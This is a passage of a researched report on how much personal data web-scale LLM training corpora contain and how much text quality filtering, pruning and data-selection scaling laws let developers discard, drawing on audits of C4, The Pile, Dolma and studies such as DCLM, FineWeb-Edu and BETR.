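| RedPajama | 34 | 69 | 1 | Elazar and colleagues |
| OSCAR | 132 | 225 | 7 | Elazar and colleagues |
| mC4-en | 74 | 1,505 | 36 | Elazar and colleagues |
| The Pile | 70 | 133 | 14 | Elazar and colleagues |
| The Pile | 33 | 0.8 | 12 | Subramani and colleagues, 2026 |

Elazar and colleagues also published their own rates, but they divided the counts for C4, OSCAR and mC4-en by the wrong corpus's token total, which makes C4 appear to contain far less personal data per token than it does.

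The C4 figures are the most reliable in the table. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) searched C4 with both Presidio and their own patterns. They found about 9 million email addresses and 20 to 22 million phone numbers, and more than 90 percent of the detections of each type were correct.

The two audits estimated that The Pile contains 38 million and 0.3 million phone numbers, a difference of more than a hundredfold. Any ten-digit number can look like an American phone number, and technical text is full of them. For example, 2147483647, the largest integer that many programs can store, begins with the area code for Dallas. When the 2026 team checked the older detector's hits across all parts of The Pile, almost none were phone numbers. The mC4-en rate also warrants caution, because a third of the hits that Elazar and colleagues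 checked in that corpus were false.

Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, is harder to compare because its developers counted documents rather than identifiers. According to *Dolma* (2024), they masked identifiers in 0.02 percent of the Common Crawl documents and removed another 0.001 percent that contained six or more. These shares look too low because C4 has about seven email addresses or phone numbers for every hundred documents, and Dolma's developers used the same detectors as Elazar and colleagues, according to the 2026 paper by Subramani and colleagues.

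*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of scraped pages, is closer to C4. A newer detection model found phone numbers in 5.6 percent of about 94,000 records and email addresses in 5.5 percent. The dataset is not a pretraining corpus, but these rates suggest that contact details are still common on the pages people scrape.

Newer training corpora may score much better on such counts while containing almost as much personal data. FineWeb-2 draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and its developers replace email addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that names and phone numbers may still be present.

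### Personal data without a fixed format

A count of identifiers in the running club's notice about Maria Keller would include only the email address. If a developer masked that address, the count would fall to zero, but nearly all the personal data would remain.

These counts leave out a lot, including names, which Presidio flagged 1.44 billion times in C4. The 2023 audit by Subramani and colleagues found these detections only about 52 percent accurate, but even if half are wrong, C4 contains more than 4,000 names per million tokens, about 80 times the number of email addresses. Many of the names belong to dead or fictional people, so this is not a count of personal data either.

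Other texts identify people without naming them. A woman using a nickname on a health forum may mention her town in one post and later write that her husband lost his job at the paper mill after a second stroke. A neighbor could easily identify the couple, but no pattern search would flag either post. A court judgment may replace the victim's name with initials and still give the street, the date and the victim's relationship to the defendant. The GDPR protects information about living relatives named in an obituary, including anything about their health or religion, but not information about the person who died.

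Some formatted identifiers, however, contain little information about anyone. Elazar and colleagues note that many email addresses and phone numbers belong to organizations. An address such as info@ followed by a company's name is usually not personal data, but staff names on the same page are. Identifier counts are therefore useful for comparing corpora or testing a masking program, but not for determining what share of a corpus is personal data.

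The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used a definition closer to the legal one when they filtered PDF files. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they aimed to remove government IDs and login details, and documents that link medical, biographical, location, employment or educational information to a specific person. They found that the filter had to account for the type of document. A home address, for example, has different privacy implications in a planning notice than in a patient's letter.

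### Where personal data is concentrated

Identifiers are very unevenly distributed. The 2023 audit by Subramani and colleagues examined the 100 C4 documents with the most detections, each with between 999 and 6,888. The researchers found that:

- 31 percent were lists of cell phone numbers with their owners' full names
- 8 percent were American voter records with names, addresses and voter ID numbers
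- 8 percent were lists of IP addresses and the companies that used them
- 5 percent were family trees
- 5 percent were logs of bank transactions

The rest were lists of product codes, coordinates and other numbers that the software had wrongly flagged as personal data. A developer could drop the directories and voter records with little risk to the model, since it learns almost nothing about language from a list of phone numbers. But about 98 percent of the C4 documents with detected identifiers had six or fewer, so removing the densest pages would leave nearly all the affected documents in the dataset.

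A single source can also contribute a lot of personal data. The Pile includes emails from Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from that archive that are also in The Pile. If the lower estimate of the number of phone numbers in The Pile is right, the Enron emails supply about a tenth of them.

Old office paperwork is another concentrated source of personal data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, reports sensitive personal data in 15,956 documents (4.0 percent), including 2,342 Social Security numbers. Most of these documents were résumés, invoices and employment forms from a time when American employers routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff.

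In CommonPool, 134 of the 168 matched résumés came from the image servers of Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. These sites copy and republish files, so a résumé may stay online after its owner deletes it from their own page. Excluding image hosts would remove many of these documents, but also a lot of harmless material.

### Special category data and children

Special category data is rarer than names and harder to count, because a sensitive word matters legally only if the text connects it to an identifiable person. The best evidence for web text comes from Japan, whose privacy law has a similar category that also covers criminal records and crime victims. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) searched 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl. A name detector flagged 1.06 million, about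 41 percent. Two small language models then looked for sensitive facts about the people in those texts, and a larger model checked the 2,373 texts that both had flagged.

That left 1,216 texts, or about one in 2,100. Medical history was the largest category with 377 texts, followed by disability with 316 and criminal proceedings with 143. There were also 89 on race, 50 on beliefs and 65 in a category the researchers added for sexual orientation and gender identity.

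The true number is probably several times higher. The researchers wanted clean examples for training a classifier, so they kept only texts on which both small models agreed. One of the models had flagged 72,262 texts, and 11 of the 100 checked by hand contained sensitive personal data. This implies nearly 8,000 sensitive texts, or about one in 330, though such a small sample gives only a rough figure. In the full corpus of 184 million texts, the lower rate would mean about 86,000 sensitive texts and the higher rate about 560,000. Both estimates leave out texts that identify people without naming them.

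Minamoto and colleagues explain that software struggles with this task because the name and the sensitive fact are often far apart, and the program has to work out whether they concern the same person. A page might name a doctor in its first paragraph and describe an anonymous patient's cancer in its tenth. A classifier that recognizes medical vocabulary would flag that page as readily as Keller's notice.

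Hong and colleagues found 142 items in their sample of CommonPool that linked a full name to sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Some described celebrities or religious leaders whose information was already common knowledge. Others came from news stories, including one that named a high school student who had attended a queer event. As with Keller's diagnosis, a developer cannot tell from such pages whether the person agreed to make the information public.

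The researchers also found children's birth certificates and passport information, and a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. These images often came from news sites and blogs. By contrast, nearly 13,000 images from websites labeled safe for kids mostly showed toys and cartoons. Of 315 images from sites in American children's privacy programs, 14 showed a child's face. Excluding sites aimed at children, as the EDPB suggests for some social networks, would therefore miss some of the most sensitive material about children.

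There is almost no evidence about children's personal data in text corpora. The identifier counts do not record anyone's age, and the closest category in the Japanese audit, juvenile protection proceedings, contained only one text.

### What remains unknown

Frontier developers do not publish counts of the personal data in their own corpora, and even open projects often lack them. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) states that The Pile's creators did not know how much sensitive data the dataset contained but expected it to contain some.

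Rates from older corpora give only a rough idea of the scale. At C4's rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 750 million email addresses, counting repeats. Outsiders cannot tell whether a frontier developer has masked most of them, replaced much of its web text with synthetic text, or added licensed collections with far more personal data. A model's output is only weak evidence of what its training data contained. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) reports that facts elicited from a closed frontier model included a religion for 81,675 subjects but only two phone numbers.

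Developers could produce better estimates at modest cost. Minamoto and colleagues calculate that their fastest type of classifier could process all 184 million Japanese texts within a day on eight processor cores. At that speed, about 440 cores could process 10 billion similar pages in a day. The classifier mostly detects sensitive topics rather than sensitive facts about particular people, so staff would still have to read samples of the pages it flags and the pages it doesn't to estimate how many people the corpus exposes.

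## How much text quality filtering can discard

Personal data is spread so widely through web text that discarding almost any large part of a corpus removes some of it. Developers already discard most of the text they crawl, because models trained on the rest score better. This is good evidence of how much text a capable model can do without, although developers choose what to discard by its value for training rather than by what it reveals about people.

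### The cost of losing text at random

Suppose a developer with 15 trillion tokens loses 8 percent of them at random. Leaving out whole sources can remove this many tokens. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the reduction changes only the data term, B/D^β, where B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

- With 15 trillion tokens, the term is 410.7 / (15 × 10^12)^0.28 = 410.7 / 4,890 = 0.0840.
- With 13.8 trillion tokens, it is 410.7 / (13.8 × 10^12)^0.28 = 410.7 / 4,777 = 0.0860.

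The predicted loss therefore rises by about 0.002, a thirtieth of the difference between the formula's predictions for Gopher and Chinchilla. By the same formula, increasing a model's size from 70 billion parameters to about 75 billion could make up for the missing text. The larger model would take no more computation to train, because it would be trained on fewer tokens, but it would cost more to run.

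The exact figure depends on how the formula is fitted. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted it to experiments on the web corpus C4 and found a steeper data exponent of 0.353, which implies that the same cut would raise loss by about 0.001. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments behind them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to small training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in computing power widened. Still, the estimate of 0.002 would have to be ten times too low for an 8 percent cut to raise loss as much as the formula predicts for halving the corpus.

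Loss is an average over all text, so it can rise only slightly even when the model fails to learn facts that only a few pages contained. A random cut also removes useful and useless pages alike. A developer that can tell them apart should be able to remove far more than 8 percent for the same increase in loss, or even improve the model.

### How developers prune a corpus

Pruning means discarding documents before training because they are redundant or unhelpful. Developers usually combine three methods: deduplication, rules and classifiers.

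Deduplication removes copies by checking each web address, document or paragraph against a compact record of those already seen. Some versions also catch near-copies, such as one press release under two headlines. If a crawl collected the running club's notice about Maria Keller 200 times, deduplication would leave one copy. The model would then be less likely to memorize her diagnosis, but the corpus would still contain it.

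Rules remove text that doesn't look like prose by testing simple features such as sentence length, repetition and punctuation. One popular rule, introduced with C4, drops paragraphs that don't end in a punctuation mark, which removes many menus and lists. The rule does not reliably protect privacy, since the audit of C4 still found lists of cell phone numbers with their owners' names.

A classifier gives each document a quality score. To train it, the developer collects a small set of good documents, such as encyclopedia articles, and a random sample of web pages, and converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The developer then scores the entire crawl and keeps the highest-scoring documents. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a variant in which Meta's team wrote down its quality requirements, had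 an older chat model judge whether pages met them, and trained a classifier on those judgments.

*Dolma* reports how much each step removed from its Common Crawl pages. Its quality filter used rules instead of a classifier. The removal percentages have different bases, so they can't be added up.

| Step | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Keep only pages in English | 61.7% of bytes |
| Remove very common paragraphs, mostly headers and menus | About 70% of paragraphs |
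| Remove repeated web addresses | 53.2% of documents |
| Remove exact copies and empty documents | 14.9% of the remaining documents |
| Apply rules from DeepMind's Gopher model | 15.2% of characters |
| Apply the punctuation rule from C4 | 22.7% of characters |
| Remove hateful or obscene sentences | 5.5–7.3% of content |
| Remove repeated paragraphs | 18.7% of paragraphs |

The first two steps alone cut 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. To test the later ones, the team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each. Filtering by rules improved the results, and adding the content filter and paragraph deduplication improved them further.

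A stricter filter for hateful and obscene text removed 29 to 35 percent of the content and generally produced better models than the filter in the table. The team still chose the looser filter because it wanted a corpus of two to three trillion tokens. Its filters flagged largely different text, so using strict settings for all of them would have left too little. A regulator might ask why a developer keeps text when removing it improved models in the developer's own tests. The developer could answer that a test on 150 billion tokens cannot show what a full-size run would lose by having less text overall.

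### Whether pruning can beat the power law

In scaling laws, error falls as a power of the amount of data, so each further improvement takes much more data than the last. Reducing a model's error rate from 3 to 2 percent might take ten times as many examples. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that progress is this slow because most additional examples teach the model little it has not already learned. If a developer could rank examples by how much they teach and discard the least useful, error might fall exponentially with the size of the pruned dataset.

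They worked this out for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a rough model briefly on all the data.
2. Measure how far each example lies from that model's boundary. Examples near the boundary are hard to classify, and distant ones are easy.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, choosing the hardest.
4. Train a new model from scratch on those examples.

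Without pruning, the error is proportional to 1/α, where α is the number of examples per parameter. Keeping a fixed fraction of the hardest examples makes the error fall faster at first, but it eventually returns to the same power law. To keep the error falling exponentially, the developer has to select a smaller fraction of an ever larger pool. This limits the theory's use for data minimization, because the developer trains on less data but has to collect more.

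The gains also depend on an accurate ranking. If the rough model's boundary is 10 degrees off the true one, pruning a very large dataset below 24 percent of its original size brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent. When data is scarce, the best strategy is to keep the easy examples instead of the hard ones, because the model has yet to learn the basics.

Sorscher and colleagues tested their predictions on image models and saw error fall faster than a power law, as predicted. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they could discard about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy by using the best rankings. Most of the rankings they compared worked poorly at that scale. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) later argued that pruning by such rankings cannot beat the power law when about 30 percent of the data or less is kept. *Why Less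 is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which a small selected dataset beats the full one, but its experiments also use ImageNet.

Only part of this carried over to language models. *When Less is More* (2023) ranked web text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a document. Compared with training on everything, training on the middle 50 percent of the ranking improved the new model's perplexity by 0.97 percent, and training on the middle 30 percent improved it by 0.80 percent. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so a 0.97 percent improvement is a drop in loss of about 0.01. Pruning discarded 70 percent of the text and still improved the model slightly, but the progress was nowhere near exponential.

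The middle of the ranking probably works best because the hardest web text is often garbage. A page of random characters is extremely hard to predict but teaches a model nothing, whereas ImageNet's curators had already removed most uninformative pictures.

A memorization score measures how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on that example. Ranking by this score was among the best ways to prune ImageNet, but in *When Less is More* it did about as well as random pruning on text, so developers have little reason to use it there. This is good for privacy, because keeping text with high memorization scores would favor facts that the model cannot work out from other documents, and private details about individuals are often such facts.

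### DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu

Two public datasets from 2024 show how much text developers can discard with classifier filtering. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest in which the model and training procedure stay fixed and only the data varies. The paper's own entry, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1 percent of a pool from Common Crawl and still contains 3.8 trillion tokens. The classifier's examples of good text were answers written for training chatbots and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

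A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64 percent on the MMLU exam, 6.6 percentage points higher than MAP-Neo, previously the best model with public training data. It also took 40 percent less computation to train. Different teams built the two models, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu dataset allows a cleaner comparison, because its developers trained models of the same size on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. To build the filter, they had a language model grade a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the grades. The filter kept about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent.

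These results make it hard for a developer to argue that it must train on everything it can crawl, but they don't show that capable models need only 1 percent of the web's text. Much of what DCLM-Baseline leaves out is duplicates, menus and pages in other languages, and the classifier removed roughly the lowest-scoring nine-tenths of what earlier steps had left. Looser filters also work better for larger training runs.

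### A scaling law with a term for quality

The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues cannot represent these gains, because it counts every token equally. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean data and falls toward 0 as the data gets worse:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

The exponent γ determines how strongly quality affects the loss. To estimate it, the researchers took samples of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens from C4 and damaged between 0 and 50 percent of the documents in each. In each damaged document, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. Damaging a quarter of the documents gave a Q of 0.75. They trained a small eight-layer model three times on each version, for 63 runs in all. The fit gave B = 1,441.5, β = 0.396, γ = 0.401 and E = 3.439.

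These values make it possible to compare three ways of using 10 billion tokens when a quarter of the documents are damaged.

| Choice | Tokens | Q | Data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 10 billion | 0.75 | 0.178 |
| Remove the damaged documents | 7.5 billion | 1 | 0.178 |
| Replace them with clean ones | 10 billion | 1 | 0.159 |

Because β and γ are almost equal, the data is worth about as much as its undamaged part alone. Removing the damaged documents therefore leaves the predicted loss unchanged and shortens training by a quarter. Using the freed tokens for clean text then lowers the predicted loss.

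The data term in Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, B/(D^β Q^γ), can be rewritten as B/(D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so lower quality has the same effect as shrinking the dataset from D to D × Q^(γ/β) tokens. The size of this effect depends on the ratio of γ to β, although they describe the model as robust to moderate damage because γ is below 1. For language modeling the ratio is 1.01, so damaged documents contribute almost nothing. In their separate translation experiments it was 0.69, so damaged sentence pairs still had some value.

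Scrambled text is a poor substitute for the pages developers argue about. A forum post about living with a stroke can't be assigned a Q from these experiments, because it is written in good English. The experiments also used only one model size for each task. The law explains why removing noise does little harm to a model, but it can't be used to decide whether personal stories count as noise.

### What classifier filtering improves

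*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) tested two assumptions developers often make: that a classifier finds web pages resembling their small set of good documents, and that they would train on such documents alone if they had enough. The researchers scored a large web corpus with classifiers based on different reference sets, then trained models of 350 million parameters on varying shares of the top-scoring text. They always kept enough text that no document had to be repeated in training.

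Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions. But for most reference sets, the model's loss on the reference documents first fell and then rose as the filter tightened. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

The explanation lies in how the score works. An ideal classifier gives a document x the score

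s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

where p_HQ(x) is the document's probability under the reference set and p_LQ(x) its probability under the ordinary web corpus. A document therefore scores well if it is much more typical of the reference set than of the web. Reference documents that look like ordinary web pages score poorly, and models trained on the filtered text get worse at predicting them. The classifier mainly pushes the corpus away from typical web text, which Nait Saada and colleagues found brings it closer to common benchmarks.

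In another experiment, they used a classifier to select the top 20 percent of the web corpus, treated that selection as a new, much larger reference set, and filtered again. A model trained on the large reference set reached 50.1 percent accuracy, while one trained on the top 1 percent from the second round reached 53.8 percent. They take this as evidence that filtering can beat training on the good documents directly, but some of the gain may come from filtering more strictly, since the large reference set was itself filtered web text, chosen with a looser cutoff.

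Nait Saada and colleagues advise developers to remove bad text at scale rather than look for a tiny "golden" set, because small sets lack diversity. For example, the Reddit explanations in their experiments number only 325,000 and cover only what people happened to ask. A classifier can learn from them what a clear explanation looks like and then find explanations of thousands of other subjects across the web, but a model trained only on the posts would never see those subjects. The advice is partly an inference, because they did not pretrain models on such tiny sets, but it fits one of their results. When they used a collection of mathematical web pages as the reference set, accuracy dropped once the filter became very strict, probably because the remaining text was too specialized.

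Small selected datasets such as LIMO and s1 have produced strong results in mathematical reasoning. Developers use them in post-training, on models already pretrained on trillions of tokens, so the results don't show that a pretraining dataset could be that small.

An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), also found that strict filtering narrows a model's abilities. The researchers filtered C4 with the classifier Google used for its PaLM model and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for the same number of steps. Removing the lowest-scoring 9 percent of the data improved question answering by 2.5 percent on average. Removing 54 percent still gave an average gain of 0.7 percent, but performance on questions about books fell by 6.7 percent. Removing the highest-scoring 27 percent instead lowered the average by 3.1 percent.

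At that scale, a developer could discard more than half of C4 without lowering the average score, but that average depends on which tests it includes. If a developer wants its assistant to talk naturally with people about illness or grief, school science questions will not show that the filter has removed most of the text in which people do so.

### Why a quality score is not a privacy score

An educational filter favors text that explains something. It will tend to drop directories, classified advertisements, property listings and forum threads in which people chat or ask for help, many of which contain contact details or intimate facts. But it will also tend to keep some text about identifiable people, such as biographies, news reports and health articles built around a patient's story, because they are informative and well edited.

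An educational filter would probably give the running club's notice a low score because it explains nothing. The filter would probably keep a charity's article on how multiple sclerosis affects endurance, even if the article used Keller as its example and gave her name, her job and the history of her symptoms. That article would reveal more about her than the notice did.

What a quality filter keeps depends heavily on its reference text. *AboutMe* (2024) lists the reference texts for several well-known filters, including Wikipedia and books for GPT-3, pages linked from Reddit for The Pile, and pages that Wikipedia cites for Meta's first LLaMA model. Wikipedia contains many biographies and often cites news reports, so a classifier trained on it or its references is likely to favor writing about named people. DCLM-Baseline's classifier was trained partly on Reddit posts and may keep more forum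 text than FineWeb-Edu's.

Few studies measure identifiers before and after quality filtering. Longpre and colleagues came closest by running a detector for names, phone numbers, addresses and emails on documents with different quality scores. High-quality documents had 1.6 to 1.8 times as many names as the average, but fewer emails, addresses and phone numbers. They were also 1.2 to 1.3 times as long, which probably explains only part of the difference in names.

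If a filter kept the top tenth of documents and they had 1.7 times the average number of names, it would remove 83 percent of the names in the corpus. A developer could truthfully report a large fall in personal data, and an even larger fall in phone numbers, but not that the filter had selected against personal data, because a random cut of the same size would have removed 90 percent of the names.

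The counts by Elazar and colleagues can't fill this gap, because the ten corpora they compared differ in sources and dates as well as in filtering. Some developers assume that quality filtering helps. For its multilingual quality filter, *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) says that its team did not measure the effect on personal information but assumes that the method can generally identify it. The results from Longpre and colleagues make that assumption doubtful for names.

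Other developers treat privacy as a separate task. Meta filtered Llama 3's data for quality and also removed websites with large amounts of personally identifiable information. The *Dolma* team compared its filters on tens of millions of documents and found that the filters for quality, duplicates and personal information mostly flagged different documents. The personal information filter overlapped somewhat with the hate speech filter, probably because hate speech often targets particular people.

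If a developer's own experiments show that low-scoring text does not improve the model, the developer can hardly justify training on the personal data in it under the necessity test. A high score is much weaker evidence that the personal data in a document is necessary. The charity's article might be valuable for its account of multiple sclerosis, and a version without Keller's name and job might teach the model just as much.

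A developer can also replace documents instead of editing them. Suppose its quality filter keeps the top 10 percent of pages, and a privacy filter then removes a fifth of those. If the privacy filter removes the same share of slightly lower-scoring pages, the developer can restore the original amount of text by keeping the top 12.5 percent. Any loss in capability then comes from replacing the removed pages with the next-best ones, and the developer can measure it by training one model on each version of the corpus.

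## Why larger training runs favor looser filters

Quality filters improve small models even when they discard most of a corpus, but the best amount to discard depends on the size of the training run. One reason is that a strict filter can leave too little text for a large run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. The filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion, so training would have to go through it more than five times. Larger models also seem able to learn from messy text that smaller ones can't use. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate how much deleting text would harm a frontier model.

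### How the best share grows with compute

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, provides the most detailed measurements. It introduces a filter called BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), which selects web pages that resemble test questions.

1. They took example questions from ten standard benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and represented each as a list of numbers.
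2. For each question, they ranked the documents by similarity. A document's score was the best rank it received for any question.
3. They trained a fast classifier to recognize the top tenth of the sample and used it to score the whole pool.

They applied BETR to Nemotron-CC, a pool of 6.3 trillion tokens, and kept the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent. They trained 53 models on each version, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion training tokens. Even the strictest filter left about 190 billion tokens, so no model had to repeat any text. They then fitted curves to the benchmark scores to find the best percentage to keep for each amount of compute.

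Keeping 3 percent was best below 10^21 FLOPs, 10 percent around 10^22 and 30 percent beyond 10^23. They summarized the trend as

F = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the training compute in FLOPs. Sixteen times as much compute therefore doubles the share. Setting F to 100 gives the point where filtering stops helping:

C^0.25 = 100 / (4 × 10^-5) = 2.5 × 10^6

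C = (2.5 × 10^6)^4 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25

By this formula, a developer with more than about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs should train on the entire pool. The formula is a weak guide at that scale, because the largest models used to fit it took about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 6,500 times less. Even the switch to 30 percent comes at more compute than any of those models used. A power law with a positive exponent also eventually passes 100 percent, even if the true optimum never does, and the researchers note that a curve that levels off might fit better.

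"The entire pool" is also much less than the entire web. Nemotron-CC's developers had already filtered the crawl lightly and removed near-copies, and 1.9 trillion of the tokens are machine-written rephrasings. When the Apple team repeated the analysis on DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool of 24 trillion tokens with many near-copies, the best share rose more slowly:

F = 6 × 10^-3 × C^0.14

This formula reaches 100 percent only at about 1.4 × 10^30 FLOPs, more than 30,000 times as much compute. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. Raising the exponent from 0.14 to 0.145, a difference that rounding could hide, would lower the compute needed to about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOPs.

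Both formulas assume that the developer chooses the best model size for each budget, which in these experiments meant 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. When the researchers fixed the size at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained for longer, the best share followed F = 0.26 × D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion tokens that gives 13 percent, whereas the first formula gives 35 percent for the same compute. Model size therefore seems to matter more than training length. This matters at the frontier because developers now train relatively small models for a long time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter.

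BETR's best share is also the best share for the ten benchmarks the filter targeted. On 39 other benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top 10 percent of DCLM-RefinedWeb averaged 44.2, the same as a model trained without the filter. A developer that wants a broadly capable model might therefore do better with a looser filter than these formulas suggest.

### Training without a filter

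In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the extreme case of no filter. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token extract of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
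| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The researchers trained models of several sizes on the sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as necessary. They compared the models by their average loss on three relatively clean datasets: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic collection Cosmopedia.

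With a 15-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never looked likely to outperform the first four filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training. With 330 million parameters or more, it outperformed all five once training was long enough. These included the English filter, even though the test sets were in English, so the larger models apparently gained something from pages the classifier had rejected.

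DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it kept only 2.1 percent of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. The researchers therefore ran another test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They then added junk to the sample, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with the words in random order. The 15-million-parameter model got worse with either kind. The 330-million-parameter model almost recovered from the random strings, and it benefited from the shuffled pages after about 11 billion tokens of training, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. A shuffled page about France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that they are related.

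This seems to contradict Subramanyam and colleagues, whose fitted law implies that damaged documents contribute almost nothing. But they replaced clean documents with damaged ones and used a small eight-layer model, while Mohri and colleagues kept all the original text and added junk to it.

False text is more dangerous than meaningless text, since a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen may learn it. The researchers derived a simple condition for when a filter helps with a question that has one correct answer. Suppose a fraction p of the relevant text supports that answer. Let r be the share of the wrong text that passes the filter, divided by the share of the right text that passes. The filter then reduces the model's error, measured as loss on that question, by

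−ln(p + (1 − p)r)

If 90 percent of the text is right and the filter passes 5 percent of the wrong text and 10 percent of the right text, r is 0.5 and the loss falls by about 0.05. With those rates reversed, r is 2 and the loss rises by about 0.10. In a small check of Common Crawl on four exam subjects, including astronomy and world religions, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one, which leaves little for a filter to improve.

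A privacy filter would probably remove right and wrong statements about astronomy at similar rates. That puts r near 1, so the model would lose little as long as enough astronomy pages remained.

### From small samples to the whole crawl

The unfiltered text needs more training to outperform RefinedWeb as the pool grows. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it did so after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten passes through one of 10 billion. A 15-fold larger pool thus required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. With an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but showed no sign of doing so on the largest.

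Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate how much compute the full 240 trillion tokens would require. They got about 10^30 FLOPs both for models trained on 600 tokens per parameter and for models trained on four passes through the pool. By the rule C = 6ND, the first projection would mean training a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes through the pool. The second would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

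These projections start from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, 1/24,000 of the target size. Some of the crossing points are themselves extrapolated from unfinished training curves. A small random sample contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl, so unfiltered text may do worse at full size than projected. The crawl predates 2023, so it probably includes little AI-generated text. The experiments covered only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, whereas many frontier models are mixtures of experts.

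Both this study and BETR measure models before post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that pretraining loss is a useful research measure that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. So neither study shows how much of the difference between filters would remain in a finished assistant.

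### Where current models stand

The table compares these crossing points with the training compute of actual models. The DeepSeek figure comes from applying C = 6ND to the published token count and number of active parameters.

| Training run or threshold | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Largest models behind the BETR formula | 6 × 10^21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining | 1 × 10^25 |
| BETR formula keeps all of Nemotron-CC | 3.9 × 10^25 |
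| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 |
| Frontier pretraining, as estimated by Mohri and colleagues | 5 × 10^26 |
| Forecast for 2030 that they cite | 10^29 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl beats RefinedWeb | About 10^30 |
| BETR formula keeps all of DCLM-RefinedWeb | 1.4 × 10^30 |

The Claude figure comes from Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish, who said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) says that some of the models below 10^26 FLOPs advanced the frontier, and some used much less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the total includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more.

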